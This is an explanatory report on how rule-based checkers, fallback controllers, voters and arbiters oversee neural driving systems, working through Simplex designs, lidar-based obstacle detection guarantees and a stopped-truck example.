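# Multi-agent oversight of safety-critical autonomous systems, with driving as the main case

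## What does it mean for AI agents to oversee a driving system?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a person. Today a large trained network usually does most of the driving, turning camera images and other sensor data into a path for the car to follow. Multi-agent oversight adds other software that can warn of trouble, reject a path before the car follows it, or take over braking and steering. The component that normally drives is the *primary controller*. Any separate component that monitors, checks or overrules it is an *overseer*, whether engineers wrote it as a short list of rules or trained it on millions of images.

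The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, defines driving to include steering, accelerating, braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The 2022 text also divided these functions into operational ones, such as braking for a sudden hazard, which work over milliseconds, and tactical ones, such as overtaking, which work over seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) now defines the two categories by what the functions involve instead of how long they take, but operational functions still have to happen faster. An overseer that needs several seconds to answer can therefore help with overtaking but is too slow for emergency braking.

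### The driving loop

A driving system senses, predicts, plans and acts, repeating these four steps many times a second as the scene changes. It first uses camera images, radar echoes and laser returns (lidar) to estimate which objects are where. It then predicts where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Next it plans a manoeuvre, such as staying in lane, and then a trajectory, which is a series of positions with a time attached to each. Finally, it computes the steering, throttle and brake commands that keep the car on the trajectory. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls the steps in this cycle monitor, analyse, plan and execute. It adds a store of knowledge that all four steps draw on, such as maps and models of how other vehicles behave.

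The steps need not run at the same rate. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a study from UCLA and three other American universities, adds overseers to driving networks in a simulator. In its main set-up, the planner and controller run 20 times a second, and a separate object detector runs on every fourth step. Each plan consists of eight positions, half a second apart, covering the next four seconds. A car at 14 m/s travels 0.7 m between control steps and 2.8 m between detector runs. These rates hold only in simulated time, because the simulator waits for slow components, which real traffic would not do.

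### Modular, end-to-end and monolithic designs

In a *modular* design, separate components handle perception, prediction and planning, and pass each other results that an engineer can read, such as a list of detected objects. An *end-to-end* driving model is a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path, and its intermediate steps are largely opaque.

A design is *monolithic* when one network turns sensor data into driving commands and no separate component can reject them. This is different from being end-to-end, and confusing the two can make an argument against unchecked networks look like an argument against end-to-end training. The *AutoAgent0* experiments add a rule-based checker to three end-to-end networks without retraining them. Each network still maps sensor data to paths, but a path reaches the controller only if the checker accepts it. The networks are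 therefore still end-to-end, but the designs are no longer monolithic.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that robots in general should not rely on an unchecked network. They accept that safety training improves how a model usually behaves, but it does not stop a wrong output from reaching the motors, and real-world training data seldom contain the catastrophic failures that matter most. Their argument is based on system structure, and they offer no experiment to support it. An obvious objection is that the added components can also fail. Törngren and colleagues warn that interactions between a driving channel and a supervising one must not create new failures. They also see little merit in simply running two full driving systems side by side, because both may share a flaw, and when they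 disagree, something must still determine which is right.

### Monitoring, validation and control

Oversight comes down to three functions, and one piece of software may perform more than one of them.

A *monitor* detects problems and raises a warning, but does not change the car's motion. Some of its evidence comes from inside the system, such as an error report or a gap between the planned trajectory and the one the car followed. Other evidence comes from the road, such as a shrinking distance to the vehicle ahead. Törngren and colleagues recommend using both, because no list of internal faults or dangerous traffic situations will be complete.

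*Validation* means accepting or rejecting a proposal before the car carries it out. A *checker* does this work. Kim and colleagues distinguish two points where it can happen. A "decision gate" screens whole plans and sends rejected ones back for replanning, and an "action gate" enforces physical limits on commands just before they reach the motors.

*Control* means substituting another action, and the component that does this is the *fallback controller*. In the architecture of *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), a nominal channel does the everyday driving, a health monitor looks for faults, and a safety channel brings the vehicle to a safe state when needed. When two channels can both command the car, an *arbiter* must determine which channel's command reaches the brakes and steering.

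### What counts as an agent

The word "agent" covers a wide range of systems. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent as "a decision-maker in a closed loop" that pursues a goal, selects its own tools, acts, and takes the result into account in its next choice. A fixed rule that brakes whenever a gap gets too short barely meets that definition. But the chapter also traces modern agents back to *reactive* architectures, which map perceptions directly to actions, often through hand-written rules. A rule-based checker, which is fast but can't plan beyond its rules, is an agent in this older sense.

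At the other end is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. *AutoAgent0* uses one mainly when the checker has rejected every path that the driving network produces. The VLM receives images from the front camera, the route instruction and the reasons for the rejection, and it picks from a library of fifteen prepared manoeuvres, including waiting, reversing and passing an obstacle on the left. Ordinary code then works out the exact path, and the VLM never controls the steering directly. If the checker rejects that path as well, the reason goes back to the VLM, which can choose a different manoeuvre. When the allowed attempts run out, the car brakes.

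An agent of this kind is not necessarily an overseer. *AgentMoT* (2026) builds the choice of tools into the driving model. For each scene, a router selects whether the model acts directly, reasons in language or predicts how traffic will develop, and the model can revisit that choice. This may well improve driving, but because the same model drives and reconsiders, nothing outside it checks for errors in the parts that both functions share.

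"Multi-agent" is ambiguous too. It can refer to several vehicles that coordinate with each other, such as trucks that exchange data to travel in a close convoy. Each vehicle has its own controls, and the difficulty is getting the vehicles to agree. It can also refer to several agents that oversee a single vehicle and share its steering and brakes. Having several agents helps because they miss different things. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a filter that enforces physical limits cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in context, while a language model cannot act in real time to prevent a collision.

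### A stopped truck

A car travels at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, along a city street. A truck has stopped 70 m ahead in the same lane. The driving network has not detected the truck, and its proposed path continues straight at constant speed. The time to collision is the distance divided by the speed, or five seconds.

The brakes limit how much of that time is usable. The checker in *AutoAgent0* assumes braking at up to 4 m/s² and adds half a second for reaction. At that rate the car needs 3.5 seconds and 14² / (2 × 4) = 24.5 m to stop. The half second adds 7 m, for a total of 31.5 m. The car reaches that distance from the truck after 2.75 seconds, so some overseer must intervene by then.

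One type of monitor compares laser returns with the list of detected objects, and would flag a solid cluster in the lane that matches no listed object. The flag justifies a closer look but does not prove that an object is there. Another type looks for signs that the driving network is uncertain, such as several candidate paths with nearly equal scores. This offers weaker protection here, because a network that has missed the truck altogether may score "straight on" with full confidence. In one simulated encounter from *AutoAgent0*, an uncertainty monitor needed three high-risk readings in a row before it could intervene, but it did not get them and the car hit a pedestrian.

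In *AutoAgent0*, the checker moves the car's outline along the proposed path and tests whether it would overlap any vehicle or fixed object in its data. The test covers the next 1.5 seconds, or the stopping time plus half a second if that is longer. At 14 m/s, it covers 4 seconds, or 56 m of road, so the path passes when the truck is 70 m away. One second later, the truck is 56 m away and the outlines meet at the end of the 4 seconds. A single predicted collision sets the path's score to zero, so the checker rejects it with 1.75 seconds to spare. It then searches the network's other proposed paths for one that slows down or changes lane in time.

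All of this assumes that the checker has its own evidence of the truck. If it took its list of objects from the driving network, it would miss the truck too and approve the same path. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *AutoAgent0* pairs a driving network that relies on six cameras with a detector that also has lidar and radar, and Törngren and colleagues also want the supervising channel to have its own sensors. Separate sensors may not be enough, though. Missing the truck reflects a limit on what the network can recognise, rather than a broken part or a programming fault. Törngren and colleagues left open whether a supervisor can make up for such limits, since simpler and more defensive perception may also report obstacles that are not there. Such reports would cause *false interventions*, in which an overseer overrides a safe action.

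If no candidate passes, the fallback controller takes over. Suppose it begins braking half a second after the rejection, when the truck is 49 m away. The car then stops about 24 m short of the truck.

A braking command helps only if the arbiter lets it through. In *AD-EYE* (2019), a simulation platform for testing safety concepts, the safety channel can always override the nominal one. Other rules are riskier. For its comparison with older methods, *AutoAgent0* let a correction replace the network's plan only if the correction scored higher. In one run, with animals crossing the road, a safe-distance rule required braking, but the network's plan scored higher, so the car drove on. It braked later but still collided.

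### Where the car should end up

Whether a stop behind the truck is a good outcome depends on where it happens. A driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. According to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the draft United Nations rules require a manufacturer to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic. A stopped truck on a city street is well within the domain of any urban system, so the car has to cope with it. Heavy snow may be outside the domain, in which case the car should end its trip.

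The state it should reach in that case, or after a failure, is the *minimal risk condition*, which the European Commission defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". Törngren and colleagues point out that simply halting could be dangerous in some places, such as the left lane of a motorway or the inside of a tunnel. Guidance for the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, prescribes no single end state, and its examples range from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

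That latitude leaves the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains. The "attainable" minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach given the limits of its own driving system. The "expected" one is the best state that the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings allow, regardless of those limits. Suppose there is an empty shoulder beside the lane, but the fallback controller can only brake in a straight line. Stopping in the lane then meets the attainable standard but not the expected one. The attainable standard is therefore lower for a car with a cruder fallback controller.

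### Why a person cannot fill this role

When a car has no driver, the nearest person who could intervene sits in an operations centre. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a statement by the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for those abroad. Sending an image to the centre and a command back therefore takes about 300 to 500 milliseconds, during which the car in the example travels 4 to 7 m. The person also needs time to understand the image, which adds to the delay.

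Human attention is the bigger obstacle. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. The staff answer requests from the cars but don't watch the cars continuously, so if a car's neural network misses a truck, they get no request about it.

Remote staff become useful once the car is standing still, because they then have time to tell whether the truck ahead has broken down or is waiting at a light. European rules fit this division of labour. Under the European Commission's definitions, a remote operator "shall not drive" the vehicle, but may ask the system to begin a safe stop, confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes at standstill, or, after a safe stop, ask it to move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. American companies mostly describe similar limits. However, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on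 answers from seven of them, reports that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, about a third of the speed in the truck example.

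## How can a simple checker keep a complex controller safe?

In the truck example, the checker could reject a bad path without knowing how the driving network had produced it. It needed only the path, the truck's position and the car's braking ability. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published a general design based on this idea, the *Simplex architecture*, in the paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, written under Sha's supervision, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

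### A verified backup and a rule for switching

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with list sorting. An engineer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program runs first, in a compartment where it can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any. A short verified routine then goes through the output once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and it usually arrives quickly.

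Checking a steering command is harder than checking whether a list is in order, because the checker often cannot tell whether the command is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the command would leave the system in a state that the backup can still control. The checker rejects any command that fails this test and allows the rest, including some that may be poor.

A Simplex system has an unverified primary controller, a verified fallback controller and a checker that switches between them. At each step, the primary controller proposes a command, and the checker predicts the state that would follow. If the fallback controller could keep the system safe from that state, the system carries out the command. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. Some designs return control to the primary controller as soon as the danger has passed, while "latched" designs wait for a separate release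 condition.

*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) requires verified switching logic as well as a verified fallback controller. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component must run on time. For example, even a correct braking routine cannot stop the car if a crashed neural network has frozen the computer they share.

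Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. That long experience provides some of the assurance that a mathematical proof would provide. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

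### Why safety carries over from step to step

A car can be unsafe before it hits anything. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The *safe set* contains only the states from which the available control can prevent all future violations. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't touched the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid the wall.

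For a car approaching a stationary truck, the safe set has a simple formula. If the distance is d, the speed v and the braking rate a, the car is in the safe set when d ≥ v²/(2a). The argument for Simplex then runs by induction:

1. The car starts in the safe set.
2. Suppose it is in the safe set now. If the checker accepts the proposed command, the next state is also in the safe set, because that was the condition for accepting it. If the checker rejects the command, the fallback controller brakes, and braking from a state in the safe set leads to another state in the safe set.
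3. The next state is therefore safe in either case, and the same reasoning applies to the step after it.

In the truck example, the car needs 24.5 m to stop from 14 m/s, ignoring reaction time, and covers 0.7 m between checks. At 26 m from the truck, continuing at constant speed would leave 25.3 m, so the checker accepts the command. At 25.3 m, it accepts again because continuing would leave 24.6 m. At 24.6 m, continuing would leave only 23.9 m, so the checker rejects the command and the car brakes, stopping 10 cm short of the truck. A real design would add a margin.

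The induction doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore replace or retrain that controller without repeating the safety proof. But they don't want the checker to replace confidence in the primary controller, and a car that constantly fell back on emergency braking would be of little use.

The induction depends on an accurate model of the car. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s². Stopping from 14 m/s then takes 32.7 m, but the checker still accepts commands at 26 m, when a collision is already unavoidable. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out more generally that a physical failure can change how the system responds to commands, and a Simplex design made for the intact system may then stop working. Their variant, RSimplex, adds control methods that tolerate such faults.

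### Checking the backup's plan instead of proving it safe

Proving that the fallback controller is safe is realistic when it only brakes in a straight line, but much harder when it has to steer around traffic to reach the shoulder. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof by checking each plan the fallback controller produces while the system is running.

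The primary controller first proposes its next command. The backup planner then builds a complete plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe, for example by pulling over and stopping. The checker simulates the whole plan. If every state along it is acceptable, the checker stores the plan in place of the old one, and the car carries out its first command, the one the primary controller proposed. If the plan fails the check, the car continues with the plan from the previous step. It does the same if the check takes too long, so a slow computation delays the car but does not remove the protection.

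The proof is another induction. The system must start with a safe plan in storage. After that, the checker only replaces one safe plan with another, so a safe plan is always available even if both the primary controller and the backup planner produce nonsense. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that this result alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejected everything would satisfy it. They therefore also prove a theorem about what they call transparency. If the primary controller's commands always leave a safe plan possible, the planner always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan, then the primary controller's commands are always carried out.

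In one case study, neural networks steered 15 simulated F-16s across a circle at the same time. Without the checker, two aircraft collided. With it, all 15 crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

This approach requires more computation during operation, and the checker still needs an accurate model of the vehicle. The plan must also end in a state that is safe indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues treat a stop at the roadside as such a state. If the engineers had defined "stopped" as safe, the checker would also accept a stop inside a tunnel or in the left lane of a motorway, where other traffic may make it dangerous.

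### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the primary controller's command completely, whereas a *safety filter* searches for the command closest to the original that keeps the system in the safe set. If the original is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues call the main type of safety filter an "active set invariance filter".

Suppose the car is 25 m from the truck at 14 m/s and the network proposes constant speed. One step later the car would be 24.3 m away, just outside the safe set. A Simplex switch would brake at the full 4 m/s². A filter would brake at about 1.1 m/s², which is enough for this step. But the car is then at the edge of the safe set, so the next step requires full braking. Making the smallest possible change to each command doesn't make the whole manoeuvre gentle. Designers can get a smoother response with a control barrier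 function, which limits how quickly the car may approach the edge, so that braking starts earlier and builds up.

Both approaches need a way to decide whether a state is in the safe set. Engineers can work out a formula beforehand, like the braking formula above. The check is then fast, but for complicated vehicles such formulas are hard to find, and those found often exclude many safe states. Alternatively, the checker can simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation and confirm that it ends in a known safe state, such as standstill. This handles changing surroundings better, but prediction errors can grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

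### Predicting every state the car could reach

A simulation follows one possible future, but the real car may brake a little worse than simulated or be slightly closer to the obstacle than its sensors indicate. *Reachability analysis* calculates a region that contains every state the car could reach within a short time, given limits on these errors. If the region touches no obstacle, no combination of errors within those limits can cause a collision during that time.

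Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, use reachability to decide when to switch controllers on a one-tenth-scale racing car. They compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with dual controls, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. Their checker computes the region the car could reach under the primary controller's command and the region each opposing car could reach. A safety controller takes over if the car's region overlaps an obstacle or an opponent's region. The check depends only on the effect of a command, so it works with both neural networks and conventional controllers.

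For the opponents, though, the checker assumes constant speed and direction over the short period ahead. If a car swerves or brakes hard, the guarantee no longer applies. Allowing for every possible swerve would restore the guarantee, but it would also enlarge the opponents' regions, so the safety controller would take over more often in harmless situations.

Reachability can be combined with the other methods. Mehmood and colleagues use it to check stored plans when the system's behaviour is uncertain, and it can also help define the safe set for a filter.

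### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has operated a system of this kind since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, monitors the F-16, whose primary controller is the human pilot. It continuously predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

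Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the system took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

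Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither organisation dates its count, so the total may have risen since. The laboratory also says that crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. It doesn't explain how it arrived at the 98 percent figure, so I would put more weight on the individual saves.

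The two organisations count saves but not false interventions, which matter because a fighter may have good reason to fly low. But Air Combat Command lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision, so the pull-up comes at the last moment. The pilot can also override it.

Auto GCAS has a large advantage over a checker in a car because the ground doesn't move and the aircraft carries a map of it. A car has to detect a truck with its own sensors before it can use a formula for stopping distance.

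### Detecting an obstacle with a guarantee

Every safe set described so far assumes that the distance to the obstacle is known, so the checker needs its own reliable way to detect obstacles. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes this easier by reducing what the checker has to perceive.

The checker doesn't need to classify objects. To avoid a collision, the car must stay out of the area that obstacles occupy, and labeling parts of that area as trucks, walls or pedestrians doesn't change its outline. Distance matters more, and the consequences of an error depend on its direction. If the checker underestimates the distance to an obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily. If it overestimates the distance, the car may brake too late, so this error needs a strict upper limit. A practical reason to leave out classification is that, in one fatal crash the paper lists,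 unstable classifications led the perception system to ignore a pedestrian.

The checker detects obstacles with Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that uses no trained network. A roof-mounted lidar sends out laser beams at different vertical angles. A line between two neighbouring hits is level on a flat road and vertical on the upright back of a truck. The algorithm marks a hit as part of an obstacle when the slope of this line changes by more than a threshold, which the researchers set at 10°.

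The algorithm provably cannot mistake an upright surface for road if two neighbouring beams hit the surface. Between the road and the surface, the slope changes from 0° to some intermediate angle and then to 90°. The two changes add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, well above the threshold.

Because the beams spread apart with distance, a more distant obstacle has to be taller for two of them to hit it. The researchers draw a straight line, y = kx + b, above the minimum heights they calculate. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The software is also light enough that one processor core handled a scan of 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the same bound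 to air taxis.

### From detection range to a speed limit

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, builds a complete safety system around this detector. The primary controller drives normally while the checker compares the controller's list of objects with the lidar detections. If the list is missing an obstacle that the car could hit within its stopping time, the checker applies the emergency brake.

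The guarantee holds only if the car can stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Call the available stopping distance D, the braking rate a and the delay before braking L. The car travels vL during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so D = vL + v²/(2a). Solving for the speed gives the limit:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the paper's simulation, a was 7.5 m/s², L was 0.01 seconds and the obstacle was the back of a sedan, 0.75 m high. The resulting speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. These values imply that D was only about 21 m, although the lidar had a range of 100 m, because the spacing of its beams limited detection. With the truck example's values of 4 m/s² and half a second, the same 21 m would allow only 11.1 m/s, or 40 km/h. A taller obstacle or a lidar with more closely spaced beams would raise the limit.

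Bad weather lowers the maximum safe speed by shortening lidar range. Using typical values for how air absorbs laser light, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, or 10 m and 1 m for their simulated car. Even with strong brakes and almost no delay, the formula then gives a maximum speed of about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s in dense fog.

To test the detector on real data, they took 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a collision risk and met the conditions of the guarantee. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these and left 163 possible misses. They inspected the 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into pieces. They concluded that the detector had missed none, which agrees with the theory but relies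 on their own judgement of those 163 cases.

They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle, using three set-ups: the driving software alone, a car that braked from the start, and the full system with the vehicle deleted from the primary controller's detections. Some runs began too close for any brakes to help, so the right comparison for the full system is the car that braked from the start. Below the speed limit, the two had the same outcomes. Above it, the full system collided more often.

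The proof holds only if the beams return a usable signal, at least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle, and the obstacle is stationary or moving away. Very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent a usable signal. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. The working software then filters noise and groups points into objects, and the proof does not rule out the noise filter removing a real obstacle.

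### Letting the checker use the network's output

Perception Simplex can respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping, and it has no information about lanes. A vehicle parked beside the car's lane can therefore set off the emergency brake. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) aims to reduce these unnecessary stops by letting the two sides exchange information.

In one direction, the checker tells the primary controller why it rejected a proposal. The selection works as follows:

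1. The primary controller proposes an action. If it meets the safety constraints, the car carries it out.
2. If it doesn't, the checker sends the constraints, such as the location of the missed obstacle, to the primary controller and requests a new proposal.
3. If the new proposal meets the constraints, the car carries it out. If not, the car takes the fallback action, which is controlled braking.

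The proof that this procedure returns only safe actions covers the three possible results: the original proposal, the revised proposal and the fallback action. The procedure returns a proposal only after it passes the check, and the researchers assume that the check never passes an unsafe action. They also assume that the fallback action is safe.

This argument is sound, but it covers only one decision at a time. To keep the car safe for a whole journey, each accepted action must also leave it in a state from which the fallback controller can recover. The stated assumptions guarantee this for the fallback action, but not for the primary controller's proposals. Engineers would have to write recoverability into the safety constraints, as in the induction for the original Simplex.

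Information also flows from the trained network to the checker, which safety engineers normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues allow it under a condition about how faults spread. The checker here guards obstacle detection. A function is *upstream* of obstacle detection if its output feeds into it, as sensor preprocessing does. If the checker also used the preprocessing output, a preprocessing fault could become a common-cause failure, and they prove that the original guarantee is then lost.

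Lane detection is different because, in the paper's model, it and obstacle detection don't feed into each other. If only obstacle detection fails, the lane information is still right and the checker still works, so the guarantee holds. The checker can then brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignore the rest. The paper excludes functions downstream of obstacle detection because feeding their output back would create a loop that its analysis doesn't cover.

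Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex when both functions fail. Suppose the network misses the truck and also misplaces the lane boundary, so that the truck seems to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would still brake, while Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle alone does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the checker. With both faults present, the probability of an unsafe plan is f₁ for Perception Simplex, f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) for Synergistic Simplex and f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no checker. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃, the results are 20, 56 and 92 percent. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but they didn't measure these probabilities.

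Such double faults may not be rare. In the paper's test system, lane and obstacle detections both come from TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model that processes the same camera and lidar data for both. The paper counts the two outputs as independent because neither feeds into the other, but a fault in their shared processing could corrupt both at once.

### What the tests found

The researchers tested the lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a parked obstacle, clear weather and no other traffic. They imitated a missed detection by recording the network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with the obstacle in place. They ran each design ten times in each scene.

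| Design | Obstacle in own lane: collisions per run | Obstacle in own lane: routes completed | Obstacle in next lane: collisions per run | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.0 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

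Both checkers prevented every collision when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, but the car never got past it, because each run ended once the car had stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane, lane information raised the completion rate from 0.1 to 0.7 without causing a collision. The network alone finished all ten of these runs and was faster, so the improved checker still stopped the car needlessly in three of them. The direction of the change is more informative than its exact size, since the test had so few runs of a single staged scene.

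TransFuser++ cannot accept safety constraints from outside, so the researchers tested replanning separately in the nuPlan simulator with a different planner. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74 percent). It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the checker would brake. No vehicle has yet driven with both links active, and the combined gain may not equal the sum of the separate gains. For instance, a planner that changes lanes early would leave the checker with fewer stops to avoid.

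All of these tests assume working sensors, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues argue that the last assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because a vehicle moving away, as on a motorway with separated carriageways, only increases the distance available for stopping. But a car that cuts in from the next lane can appear well inside the stopping distance, and a pedestrian crossing the road isn't moving away. In those cases the speed limit doesn't guarantee that the car can stop in time, even if the lidar detects the obstacle immediately.

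## How are several overseers arranged, and who decides when they disagree?

A single checker can disagree only with the primary controller, and the Simplex switching rule resolves that disagreement in the checker's favour. With a second overseer, engineers must also decide which verdict counts when the two overseers differ, what the car does if one of them sends nothing, and how long the car can wait for a slow one.

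### Checks in series

In the simplest arrangement, a command passes through several checks in a row, and any of them can stop it. For example, in the guardrail that Kim and colleagues propose for robots, a plan has to pass the decision gate before the controller turns it into motor commands, which then have to pass the action gate.

Suppose the driving network has missed the stopped truck and plans to go straight on. If the decision gate misses the truck too, the action gate can still brake, provided it measures the gap with its own sensors. Kim and colleagues give the gates separate responsibilities so that engineers can test and replace each one on its own. But the chain protects less well against errors in interpreting what a scene means. If the decision gate wrongly approves a route around the truck through a fire crew's cordon, the action gate detects free space there and lets the car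 pass.

Wrong rejections add up along the chain. Kim and colleagues warn that if every gate applies its strictest rule independently, the robot may have no plan it can carry out. They suggest that the decision gate approve a doubtful plan provided the action gate can keep the extra distance the plan requires.

Designers must decide how the system treats a gate that doesn't respond. Counting silence as approval leaves the car unchecked when a gate fails, while counting it as rejection stops the car. The decision gate is the most likely to respond late, since it may use a large, slow model. Kim and colleagues propose that the action gate apply cautious adjustments until the decision gate responds. In the truck example, the car could slow down while the decision gate determines whether the truck is parked or queuing.

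### Channels that vote

*Triple modular redundancy* uses three complete driving systems side by side. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, model a version for motorways. Each system, or channel, does everything from reading sensors to computing commands, and the software differs between channels to make shared faults less likely. Healthy channels may therefore produce different paths, so the components that compare them, called voters, check whether the outputs are similar enough. If two channels agree, the voters forward their output to the brakes and steering. If no two outputs are similar enough, the voters send nothing, and the car carries out a stopping manoeuvre that it stored earlier.

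Applied to the stopped truck, these rules give the following results:

| Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Brake | Straight on | The car brakes |
| Brake | Change lane | Straight on | No majority, so the car makes the stored stop |
| Brake | Change lane | Silent | No majority, so the car makes the stored stop |
| Straight on | Straight on | Brake | The car hits the truck |
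| Straight on | Silent | Silent | The car hits the truck |

In the second and third rows, two channels each find a safe answer, but the car uses neither because the answers differ. The stored stop may not suit the situation, and Drago and colleagues assume that it succeeds only with a certain probability. In the fourth row, two channels share a blind spot and outvote the one that detected the truck. In the last row, a rule lets the car continue on a single surviving channel, with nothing left to compare it with. This can also happen when the voters work to a deadline, because a late output counts as missing and two slow channels can leave the third in sole control.

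Voting measures agreement, which is only indirect evidence of safety. *The Safety Shell* (2023) instead proposes that channels cross-check each other to detect limits in what a driving system can recognise, with as little loss of availability as possible.

### A driving channel, a checker and a fallback

The channels can also have different jobs. In 2020 the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed a design with a primary controller, a checker, a fallback controller and an arbiter. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, from an Austrian company that develops safety technology for cars, describes how it works. One command takes this path:

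1. The primary controller computes a path and sends it to the checker and the arbiter. The fallback controller does the same with a path that ends in a safe stop.
2. The checker tests both paths against its own model of the surroundings and sends its verdicts to the arbiter.
3. The arbiter forwards the primary controller's path if the checker has approved it, and otherwise the fallback controller's.

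With the truck ahead, the checker rejects "straight on" and the arbiter forwards the fallback controller's stopping path, which is ready because that controller runs all the time. If the checker wrongly approves "straight on", the car hits the truck even though a correct stopping path was available. If it wrongly rejects a good path, the car stops unnecessarily. Drago and colleagues add that when the fallback controller fails, the primary controller produces only manoeuvres that lead to a minimal risk condition, so the car ends its trip while it still has one channel that can drive.

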